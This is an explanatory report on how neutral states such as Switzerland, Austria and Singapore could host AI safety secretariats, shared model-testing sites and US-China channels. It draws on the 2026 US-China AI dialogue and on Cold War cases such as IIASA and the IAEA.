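# Neutral Host States and Intermediaries for AI Safety Institutions

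## What does a neutral host or go-between do?

A neutral host state is a country outside a rivalry that lets the rivals use its territory for talks, an organization's headquarters, or a facility both sides need. A go-between, or intermediary, carries messages and sometimes proposals between governments that will not deal with each other directly. One country often does both jobs. Switzerland has done so since the nineteenth century, Vienna houses a cluster of international organizations, and Singapore, Norway, Qatar and Oman have all brought hostile parties together. People who work on AI safety have taken up the idea because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which distrust each other, and several safety tasks (testing dangerous models, passing on warnings of accidents, checking compliance with an agreement) need both countries to cooperate.

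Suppose a laboratory in one of these countries has trained a model that may be able to design a pathogen or break into a power grid. Both governments want to know whether it can. The country that owns the model will not send the model's weights abroad, because anyone who copies these learned numbers, which make up the trained system, can run it. The rival's specialists need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who has seen them can train the model to pass. Neither government will let its experts work inside the other's laboratories either, so they have nowhere to hold the test.

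Companies and outside testers face a mild form of this problem even when they are on good terms. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe testers who cannot protect their questions and developers who will not release their weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds a risk that securing the files does not remove: a tester who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Governments also need to know whom to contact on the other side, and a host can provide a meeting place but cannot appoint their representatives. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution clearly owns model evaluation or risk-reduction diplomacy with China, and Beijing has a similar problem.

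### A seat, a testing site and a channel

Proposals for neutral hosting often run together three services that make very different demands on the host.

The most familiar service a neutral host provides is a seat for a secretariat, the permanent staff who schedule an organization's meetings, keep its records and circulate its warnings. The organization mostly needs legal protections and visas from the host. A headquarters agreement, the treaty between an organization and its host state, settles whether police may enter the building, whether a court may seize the files and whether the host must admit delegates from every member. The rule that keeps host authorities out of the premises and archives unless the organization consents is called inviolability. *Safer together*, an analysis on the OECD's AI policy site, compares a fixed secretariat with a rotating one for the network of AI safety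 institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. A fixed seat provides continuity and an established staff, but other members may see the host as biased. Rotation spreads the influence, but the organization loses some institutional knowledge at each handover. Putting a fixed seat in a neutral state is an attempt to keep the continuity while avoiding the suspicion of bias. A larger body, such as the international AI agency that Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, would face the same choice.

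A testing site asks for chips, electricity and physical security. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the fullest account of how such a site could work. Their scheme uses two data centres, one in the inspected state and one on neutral territory, and both sides check the hardware in each. It runs as follows:

1. The inspected state trains or runs its models at home. Special hardware issues cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data were without revealing them, and the rival receives the codes.
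2. Later the inspected state brings the actual records, in encrypted form, into the neutral data centre.
3. Machines there confirm that the records match the earlier codes, then run the rival's secret tests on them.
4. Only the results leave the building, and both sides see them.

Neither party learns the other's secret, and the inspected state keeps control of its own computers. Harack and colleagues mention variants in which a third party supplies more than the land. Neutral parties could hold an extra set of decryption keys, or a third state could supply its own monitoring equipment, so that a mismatch between the three systems would alert everyone. They also suggest using several neutral facilities in different jurisdictions as a check on one another.

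No existing system does all of this. The scheme handles only rules that software can check, and it works poorly with models that use the internet while running. Harack and colleagues also write that no civilian AI data centre is thought able to withstand serious attacks by a competent cyber power. This is a serious limitation, because the data centre would hold the secrets of two such powers. An earlier design, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), relied on a "trusted cluster" of chips with no connection to outside networks, on which the parties would re-run small pieces of a training run to check whether the declared record was genuine. The paper says that keeping such a cluster compatible with the inspected state's own machines could be hard, and expresses hope for methods that need only a small neutral cluster for light checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements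 About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a mutually trusted data centre is one to six years away. Until chips are more secure, the same paper suggests, the parties could limit what information leaves the site and use resident staff with little outside contact, which needs less research but more political will.

Technology might make a neutral building unnecessary for some parties. Trask and colleagues tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, against private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in the local context, and neither side saw the other's material. They used a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts everything in its memory and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, so each party can check the program before sending it any data. The protection holds unless the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, the operator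 was Google, which also owned the model, and Nvidia made the graphics chip. A friendly institute can accept that arrangement, but a Chinese ministry would have far less reason to send its test questions to an American chip in an American cloud, so a site under a third party's physical control could still be useful.

The remaining service, providing a venue or a channel, needs almost no equipment. The host must be discreet, so that the parties can meet or exchange messages without a public commitment, and must have working contacts with decision-makers on both sides. Geneva has an advantage here because nearly every country keeps a diplomatic mission there, as the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Good offices* (2026) points out. Hosting public events is part of the same service. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*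 (2025) announced the government's intention to hold the summit in Geneva.

A state may be able to do one of these jobs well but not another. Hosting a round of talks requires a few days of goodwill, while running a testing site requires importing hardware for years, with the continuing permission of whoever makes the hardware.

### Good offices, mediation and protecting powers

Diplomats have separate names for the things a go-between does.

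A third state provides "good offices" when it helps parties make contact, for example by offering a venue or carrying messages, without proposing terms. According to a 1992 United Nations handbook on the peaceful settlement of disputes, the third party usually meets each side informally, learns its position and passes it to the other, travelling between the capitals if necessary.

In mediation, the third party also makes its own proposals or presses the parties to accept a compromise. It still needs their agreement, and the United Nations Guidance for Effective Mediation (2012) includes consent in its definition of mediation.

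A protecting power represents one state's interests in another when the two have broken off relations or are at war. It looks after the first state's citizens and property and delivers messages, which the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland's good offices* (2025) calls a "postman service". Switzerland has represented the United States in Iran this way since 1980. It held eight such mandates in February 2026; Swissinfo reports a wartime peak of 219 in 1943/44.

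*Good Offices, Mediation and Convening Authority*, from the United Nations University's policy research centre (UNU-CPR), finds no single internationally recognized definition of good offices. The Swiss government uses the phrase to cover hosting, mediation and protecting-power work, while the Swiss diplomat Probst (1989), in *Good Offices*, distinguished a strict legal sense from the others. The strict sense is more useful for judging a host, because a state that carries messages takes a smaller political risk than one that proposes terms. In practice, the roles blend into each other. The UN handbook describes the 1962 talks over West New Guinea, where a "moderator" arrived to help draft an agenda for formal negotiations and came to think that the secret talks would have to produce the agreement itself.

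### Four meanings of "neutral"

In law, neutrality is the status of a state that takes no part in a war between others. Two treaties set out its main duties. Under the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), which covers war on land, belligerents may not move troops or munitions across neutral territory or build stations there to communicate with their forces, and the neutral state must not allow them to. The *Convention Concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907) bars belligerents from using neutral ports as bases and forbids neutral governments from supplying either side with war material. Neither treaty requires a neutral state to stop private companies from selling arms to a belligerent, but if it restricts such exports, the land convention requires it to apply the restrictions equally to both sides.

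These duties under the Hague rules apply only in war, not while two powers merely sanction, threaten and spy on each other. The rules also don't require a neutral state to be indifferent about who is right. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, for example, presents Switzerland's adoption of most EU sanctions on Russia as compatible with neutrality. An AI testing site would raise questions that the drafters of 1907 could not foresee. Computing power that the host's government lent to one belligerent's armed forces might well count as war material. A shared facility that both belligerents used on equal terms would be easier to defend. A neutral state that applied export controls on chips to only one belligerent could also run into difficulty with the rule of equal treatment, which covers anything that "can be of use to an army or a fleet".

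Permanent neutrality is a standing commitment to stay neutral in all future wars. The European powers recognized Switzerland's in 1815, at the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Austria's came out of a bargain in 1955. According to Austria-Forum's encyclopedia entry *Neutralität*, an Austrian delegation signed a memorandum in Moscow that April promising neutrality on the Swiss model, a month before the State Treaty. The *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955) followed in October. It declares neutrality "of her own free will" and rules out military alliances and foreign bases. Such a commitment binds the neutral state more firmly than it binds its neighbours, as when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 even though Belgium was permanently neutral.

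Non-alignment is a policy of joining no great-power bloc. It does not carry the legal duties of neutrality, and a government can change it without breaking a treaty. Singapore's position is close to this, though it lets American warships and aircraft use its facilities. Ang (2026) writes in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that the country has spent decades presenting itself as a place all sides can trust.

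The other well-known go-betweens, Norway, Qatar and Oman, fit these categories badly, and none has made a commitment like the Swiss or Austrian one. Norway belongs to NATO and has promised to treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all, so it could be neutral in a distant war but hardly in one that began with an attack on the United States. Qatar hosts a large American air base, which Austria's law would forbid. Oman is closer to non-aligned and maintains relations with Iran, but it has given American forces access to its bases since 1980.

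For a go-between, perceived neutrality, meaning that the rival parties themselves accept a state as impartial, matters more than legal status. The UN handbook requires a third party to be acceptable to every side, but not to have any particular legal status. It names four states that offered good offices directly in the decades after 1945: the United States between France and Thailand, Switzerland between France and the Algerians, the Soviet Union between India and Pakistan, and France over Vietnam. Only Switzerland was permanently neutral. When Russian warships fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in 1904, the two governments sent the matter to an inquiry in Paris, although France was Russia's ally. It is less clear whether acceptance also matters more than legal status for a permanent seat, because an organization must stay with its host through crises that nobody had in mind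 when they chose it.

### Rupture, and the claim under test

A geopolitical rupture is a breakdown of ordinary dealings between states. It has three main steps, each of which puts a different strain on a host:

- *Sanctions*: one side freezes assets, bans travel or restricts trade. Embassies stay open, but an organization may have trouble paying staff, admitting delegates or buying equipment.
- *Broken relations*: the embassies close. The two governments need a protecting power or some other channel for routine business, and a shared organization may be one of the few places where their officials still meet.
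- *War*: the duties of neutrality begin to apply, and each belligerent has a reason to treat the other's staff and data as targets.

States can skip a step or stop at one. Ecuador and Mexico broke off diplomatic relations in 2024 without going to war, and the United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations for more than four decades before their 2026 war.

The case for neutral hosting rests on the claim that a neutral seat lets an institution keep working when its members fall out. The proposed reason is that a rival with the headquarters in its capital can refuse visas, search offices or cut off the money. In a third country, neither rival has that control, and neither has to visit the other's territory to attend. This means that the institution keeps doing its job after a rupture and does it better than it would have elsewhere, which is a stronger claim than that rivals like to meet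 in Geneva.

The main rival explanation is that membership and decision rules determine whether an institution survives, and that its location matters little. A body that can act only by consensus is blocked when one member objects, wherever it is based. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for example, has this rule and an office in neutral Vienna. For this reason, some designers of AI agreements start with the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an Executive Council with the United States and China as its first members, argues that having fewer parties makes an agreement more flexible, and would have each of the two countries also verify compliance itself.

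The two explanations are also hard to test separately. The UN's mediation guidance calls the parties' political will the determining factor for success, and rivals with enough will to preserve an institution are also the most likely to agree on a neutral home for it. Geneva's neutrality may therefore contribute little to the survival of an organization based there. The informative cases are those where the seat and the rules favor different outcomes: organizations that stalled despite a neutral seat, and organizations that kept going on a rival's soil, as the United Nations did in New York throughout the Cold War.

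## Which AI safety talks and bodies use neutral states, and what is proposed?

Neutral and non-aligned states contribute to AI diplomacy mostly by hosting meetings. Geneva and Singapore have hosted several of the best-known ones, but the main international bodies on AI safety have their staff in New York and London, and no country has a shared site where rival powers can test each other's models. In September 2026, the United States and China set up an AI dialogue and an incident-reporting channel in New York and Washington, without an outside host.

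### Meetings in Geneva and Singapore

In 2023 the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization, brought people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere to Geneva for two meetings with Chinese experts, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. The first official talks on AI between the United States and China followed there on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California to hold them. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second session before Biden left office. The clearest commitment of that period came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi, both in Lima for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

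In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The UN chose Geneva partly for convenience, since the Dialogue ran alongside AI for Good, the annual conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency based in the city. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti told the first meeting that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

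Switzerland will host the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The summit continues a series that began in Britain in 2023 and has since been held in South Korea, France and India. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Most of the hosts have no claim to neutrality. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about CHF 6 million. The government wants private sponsors to help pay, but their money may not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

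Switzerland will leave the meeting of heads of state and government out of its 2027 AI summit in Geneva to save money, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. This could make the summit less useful for bringing rivals together, because presidents have made every notable US-China commitment on AI so far. Ministers, companies and scientists can still form partnerships there, which is what the Swiss government says it wants from the event.

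Singapore has made more deliberate use of its position between the two powers. In April 2025 it gathered more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, many of whom were already in the city for a large machine-learning conference. They included researchers from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorts the open problems into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. It also identifies research that competitors could share without giving up an advantage, such as ways of verifying what a system does. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped organize the conference, told Wired that Singapore gets on with both East and West. He said the country does not expect to build the most powerful systems itself,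 so it has every reason to encourage talks between the countries that will. The participants spoke for themselves, and the report does not bind any government.

### Where the secretariats are

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The UN Secretariat in New York supports it through its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, though two Americans and two Chinese serve on it in a personal capacity. The panel's staff were already based in the United States, and moving them to Geneva would not have answered the US objection.

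The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has its secretariat in London at the British government's AI Security Institute. About thirty countries, including China, nominated advisers for the first edition in 2025. China therefore took part without a neutral host, though sending an adviser to a scientific review is a small commitment for a government.

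Britain also coordinates the international network of AI safety institutes. The United States chaired the network at its launch in San Francisco in November 2024. The members later renamed it to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Singapore is a member and has led some of the network's joint tests. China is not a member, and moving the coordinating role from London to Singapore would not change that unless the members also voted to admit China.

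### The United States and China talk directly

In September 2026 the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York during an eighth round of trade talks. The Chinese commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls it simply their first AI dialogue, but the two countries had already held an AI session in Geneva in 2024.

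Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both arrangements but called the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue. Trump set limits at once, telling reporters that the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

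It is still unclear how the incident channel will work. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreed text defines an incident and who will staff the channel on each side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country first needs rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff, perhaps from their existing AI safety institutions. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause grave physical or economic damage, such as a hospital being forced to close because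 an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should be told quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that, before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. This would be modest cooperation. Each country could describe its methods without giving the other access to its models, so they would not need a shared building.

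The presidents met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. They talked for an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three accounts of what they agreed on AI have come out:

- Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.
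- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.
- Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

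Bessent's version is the most specific. It goes further than the 2024 nuclear commitment because it covers all major military operations. But it rests on his description in a television interview, and he mentioned no way to check compliance.

No third state appears in these accounts as host, messenger or witness. China hosted APEC, and 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a report from a Taiwanese news site, lists only American and Chinese officials beside Trump and Xi. Vladimir Putin also met the two presidents that week, but according to KJZZ the three agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks. The Taiwanese site's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dates the next AI dialogue to 27 November and says officials are preparing it within the trade mechanism, but gives no venue.

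Third countries played an earlier, indirect part. The trade mechanism now used for the AI dialogue dates from May 2025, when American tariffs on Chinese goods stood at 145 percent and negotiators from the two governments met in Geneva. Their joint statement allowed later rounds to be held in China, the United States or a third country. For the rest of that year they met in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Three of those cities are in NATO countries, so legal neutrality was evidently not required. Once relations had warmed, the negotiators could meet in New York. The two governments seem to have wanted a third country as host only while the dispute was at its worst.

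### What people have proposed

The proposal that argues most directly from neutrality is *A Politically Neutral Hub for Basic AI Research* (2019), by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger of the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich. They worried that competition between states was shaping AI and that only a few states would benefit from it. Researchers from many countries would work at the hub on the responsible and peaceful use of AI, and Switzerland would take the lead because it is politically neutral and has strong universities. Basic research suits a neutral host fairly well, since scientists publish much of it anyway. Work on the most capable models is much harder to share because companies now guard the models and the methods used to build them.

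The Swiss foreign ministry, ETH Zurich and its sister university EPFL launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at Davos in January 2024. Its partners include a Finnish supercomputing centre and the organization Data Science Africa. ICAIN gives researchers from poorer countries access to supercomputers and expertise for projects on development goals. It is based in Switzerland because Swiss institutions started it and supply much of the computing power. Its founders wanted to widen access to AI and gave it no role as an intermediary between the United States and China.

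"CERN for AI" is a label for several quite different plans. CERN is an intergovernmental laboratory near Geneva where member states share the cost of machines that none would build alone. Some advocates want a European counterpart to the American AI companies. The European Union would pay for it, so the facilities would go to participating countries. Swissinfo has reported that Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, risks exclusion from this European version.

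Other plans under the same label focus on safety. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues describe an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy and colleagues, proposes that member states build one highly secure laboratory and prohibit everyone else from developing the most advanced systems. Neither paper specifies a location. This matters little for the AI Safety Project, whose researchers could work from several places. It matters more for MAGIC, because the host would have the world's only permitted frontier laboratory on its territory, and the choice of country could decide whether the great powers joined.

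An "IAEA for AI" would inspect AI laboratories, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need such a body for superintelligence. It would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. A month later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he favoured the idea but that only member states could create the agency. Neither statement listed members or named a seat. The location of the headquarters would matter less than the inspectors' right to enter data centres in places such as Texas or Inner Mongolia, which a headquarters agreement with Austria or Switzerland cannot grant.

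Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi used the 2025 APEC summit to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would set governance rules and increase cooperation, and that Chinese officials said it could be based in Shanghai. Shanghai would not be a neutral seat, because China would gain the host's powers over entry and premises, along with the prestige of having founded the body. A government that feared this could ask for Geneva instead, but the United States has a broader objection. Dawn notes that it has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, and at the 2026 summit Trump said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

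Each host of the AI summits currently prepares its own event and chooses its own theme, so there may be nobody to follow up at the next summit on promises made at the last. A permanent secretariat in a neutral state could do this, though the summits would face the same choice between a fixed and a rotating office that the OECD analysis set out for the network of institutes. Rösti has said that Switzerland wants stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The published Swiss plans mention partnerships and initiatives that would outlast the summit, but not a standing secretariat.

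Recent papers on verifying AI agreements give the most exact reasons for a neutral location. Harack and colleagues propose putting one of their two data centres on neutral territory so that neither party controls the building that holds both sides' secrets. Both sides must accept the territory, and in principle many countries could provide it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also depends more on the parties trusting a data centre than on the host country's legal status. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies mainly on gathering AI chips into declared facilities and monitoring them there, so most of the work would take place in the countries that own the chips.

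### The arguments over a neutral home

Rösti's case for Geneva is that international organizations, scientific institutions and diplomatic missions are already there. A new secretariat could draw on delegates who know each other and on a host used to admitting people from everywhere. This is a good argument for a small office that has to deal with many governments. It is weaker for the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, because their officials can already reach each other through embassies, trade negotiators and, in 2026, frequent meetings between their presidents.

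Continuity is a better reason. The direct dialogue depends on unusually warm relations between two men. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", an assurance that doesn't cover their successors. The two governments also conduct the dialogue through their trade talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If those talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily end too. A secretariat with its own staff and budget would at least still be staffed. But the governments might not keep sending delegates and paying their dues, and the American vote against the UN panel is a bad sign.

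Distance from the laboratories is a disadvantage of neutral hosting for any work on the models themselves. The engineers who understand the leading American systems are mostly in California, and their Chinese counterparts are in cities such as Beijing and Hangzhou. Ho and colleagues saw this difficulty in their proposed AI Safety Project. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems, and those companies might refuse it adequate access. American policy could be another obstacle. KJZZ reports that in November 2026 Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, and a neutral testing site would need chips from the same industry.

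A small host also has little leverage. Switzerland cannot make OpenAI submit a model or Beijing disclose an accident. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, the same two delegations would have achieved about as much in Geneva.

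A direct line carries urgent warnings faster than a third capital can, and fewer people see them, but the other side may still not believe the message. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese power network. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. American officials could deny it within minutes, but the proof would be in computer records that they might not want Chinese specialists to read. Examiners from a third country could perhaps read the records and report only their conclusion, much as the inquiry in Paris did after the Dogger Bank shooting. They would need technical skill that both governments respected and access to the company's records within hours, and a host country's neutrality would not guarantee either.

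## Did neutral seats keep organizations working through the Cold War?

During the Cold War, several organizations and negotiations with members from both blocs met in Vienna, Geneva or Helsinki. Most outlasted the period's crises, but the neutral location was seldom the main reason. Neutrality made it easier to find a place both blocs would accept. Once a crisis came, survival depended more on whether the superpowers still wanted the work done, who the members were and how they voted.

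### The East-West institute at Laxenburg

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is probably the best case for neutral hosting. President Lyndon Johnson proposed it in 1966 as one of several ways to build links with the Soviet bloc, and its founders signed the charter in London in October 1972. Scientists from both blocs studied shared problems such as energy supply and pollution at its seat, a castle at Laxenburg, south of Vienna. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) gives a detailed history. McDonald worked at the institute and relied mainly on American documents.

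The American negotiators preferred London or Paris to a neutral city, and the academics they consulted ranked Vienna very low. In 1969 the two sides agreed orally to put the institute in Britain, with a Soviet council chairman and an American director. The Soviet negotiators later pressed for Vienna, listing its neutrality as one of many attractions, along with its low cost of living, tax concessions and infrequent strikes.

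Austria became the host because of money and a legal problem. France offered a site at Fontainebleau but withdrew it as the estimated cost of renovation rose, while Austria was willing to pay much of the bill for Laxenburg. Austria could also grant exemptions from tax and customs without a formal agreement between governments, which France would have needed to match them. The United States and West Germany refused to sign one because an East German organization would be a founding member, and they did not want to treat East Germany as a normal state. The negotiators chose Laxenburg in a divided vote a month before the institute's founding.

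They had settled most of the other terms by then:

- The twelve members were scientific organizations, such as national academies, and not governments.
- The American and Soviet members each paid a third of the budget, and the others shared the rest.
- Council decisions needed the support of three-quarters of the founding members, so either bloc could block them.
- The institute avoided military and strategic subjects and did no confidential research.

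The first director, Howard Raiffa, took the last rule so seriously that he never locked his office. A testing site for dangerous AI models could copy the voting rule, but it couldn't leave its offices unlocked, because both sides would bring secrets there.

The crisis came with the Reagan administration, which wanted to isolate the Soviet Union and cut the institute's American funding. In 1981 a British magazine accused the institute's Soviet secretary of espionage. He denied it but resigned. In March 1982 the White House science adviser, George Keyworth, confirmed that the government was withdrawing its support. He complained of Soviet abuse of the institute and said American involvement would be particularly inappropriate after Poland imposed martial law. The US National Academy of Sciences then gave notice that it would leave at the end of the year.

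The US government was not itself a member, so its decision to stop paying did not end American membership. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Massachusetts, took over the membership on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million for that year, 57 percent of what it owed, while the Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before. Research continued with less money. Britain's Royal Society also left, and the body that hoped to replace it could not find the funds. From 1984 the US government would consider supporting individual projects, though each proposal took more than a year to pass review. The government resumed full funding in 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

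The Soviet Union almost left as well. McDonald writes that Moscow had decided at a high level to withdraw in 1982, since many officials saw no reason to pay if the American government did not. Jermen Gvishiani, who had negotiated the institute's founding for the Soviet side, gathered party officials to lobby his superior, who then persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who became Soviet leader that November. The institute kept Soviet support because it had a well-connected patron in Moscow, and he might easily have failed.

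Historians disagree about how much the contact achieved. Rindzeviciute (2016), in *The Power of Systems*, describes the institute as a rare zone of freedom for leading Soviet scientists and credits it with preparing the way for important advances in science and policy. Dayé (2018), reviewing her book in *Rindzevičiūtė*, finds it plausible that the policy sciences helped open up the Cold War world but thinks she does not fully explore the argument. McDonald, though an insider, found little evidence that what people learned at Laxenburg systematically reached policymakers in any member country. The institute clearly kept scientists working together. For example, an American and a Russian who met there in 1981 co-wrote at least thirteen papers while there.

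### The nuclear agency in Vienna

Austria regained full independence in 1955 and wanted a major international agency to mark the occasion. In the spring of 1956 it began asking governments to put the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. By May the city was far ahead, according to the U.S. Department of State memo *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*. The Soviet bloc, India and many Western European countries supported it. American officials saw technical advantages in Geneva, but they expected to lose if they opposed Vienna. They also feared Moscow would tell the Austrians that the West had abandoned them.

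Minutes that the human-rights group ICAAD has put online show that other American officials, at the US Atomic Energy Commission, preferred a headquarters in the United States, with Geneva as their second choice. Neutrality cannot explain the choice of Vienna over Geneva, because Switzerland was neutral too. One difference was that Austria belonged to the United Nations and Switzerland did not. Historians have not fully explained the choice, and the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* calls the subject under-examined.

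Mueller's *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?* shows that the Soviet Union held Austria up as an example of what a Western state could gain by declaring neutrality. If Moscow backed institutions in Vienna partly to advertise neutrality, it is hard to separate the effects of a neutral seat from those of Soviet support.

The two superpowers at first disagreed over safeguards, the agency's inspections of nuclear material. The Soviet Union joined despite "complete skepticism" about the agency's effectiveness, according to the National Security Archive (2017), and it and India opposed the American plans for inspection. The Soviet Union changed its position in the early 1960s. Reyes (2024) recounts in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich* that the two governments later wrote identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented them to other countries as settled. Both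 already had the bomb and wanted to stop others from getting it. That shared interest explains their cooperation better than the agency's neutral seat does, because the agency was already in Vienna when they disagreed.

The agency's worst membership crisis of the period began on 24 September 1982. Israel had bombed an Iraqi research reactor the year before, and Iraq asked the agency's General Conference to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials. IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) sets out what happened next:

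1. The vote on Iraq's proposal was tied at 40 to 40, so it failed.
2. Madagascar's delegate said that he had been present and wanted the conference to record his vote in favour.
3. The president accepted the late vote on the advice of the agency's legal director, and an American appeal against his ruling failed.
4. The proposal therefore passed by 41 to 40, and the conference adopted the amended resolution by 41 to 39.
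5. The British, American and Italian delegations left the hall.

The Soviet Union voted with Iraq. Austria, Switzerland, Sweden and Finland voted with the United States, so the host government was on the losing side and could not prevent the walkout. The voting rules mattered much more than the host's position. Suspending a member's rights required a two-thirds majority, as the American delegate pointed out, but a simple majority could reject a delegation's credentials and so keep it out of the session.

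The United States suspended its participation and stopped paying its contributions. The other members carried on, and the conference had approved the next year's budget earlier that afternoon. Many in Washington soon saw the boycott as a mistake. Critics said that it weakened the agency and cast doubt on the American commitment to non-proliferation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency*. President Reagan ended the boycott in February 1983. The United States returned because it needed the inspections, and it would probably have had the same reason to return to an agency in Paris or New York. The dispute is also a limited test of neutral hosting, because it concerned Israel and neither superpower was objecting to the other's presence.

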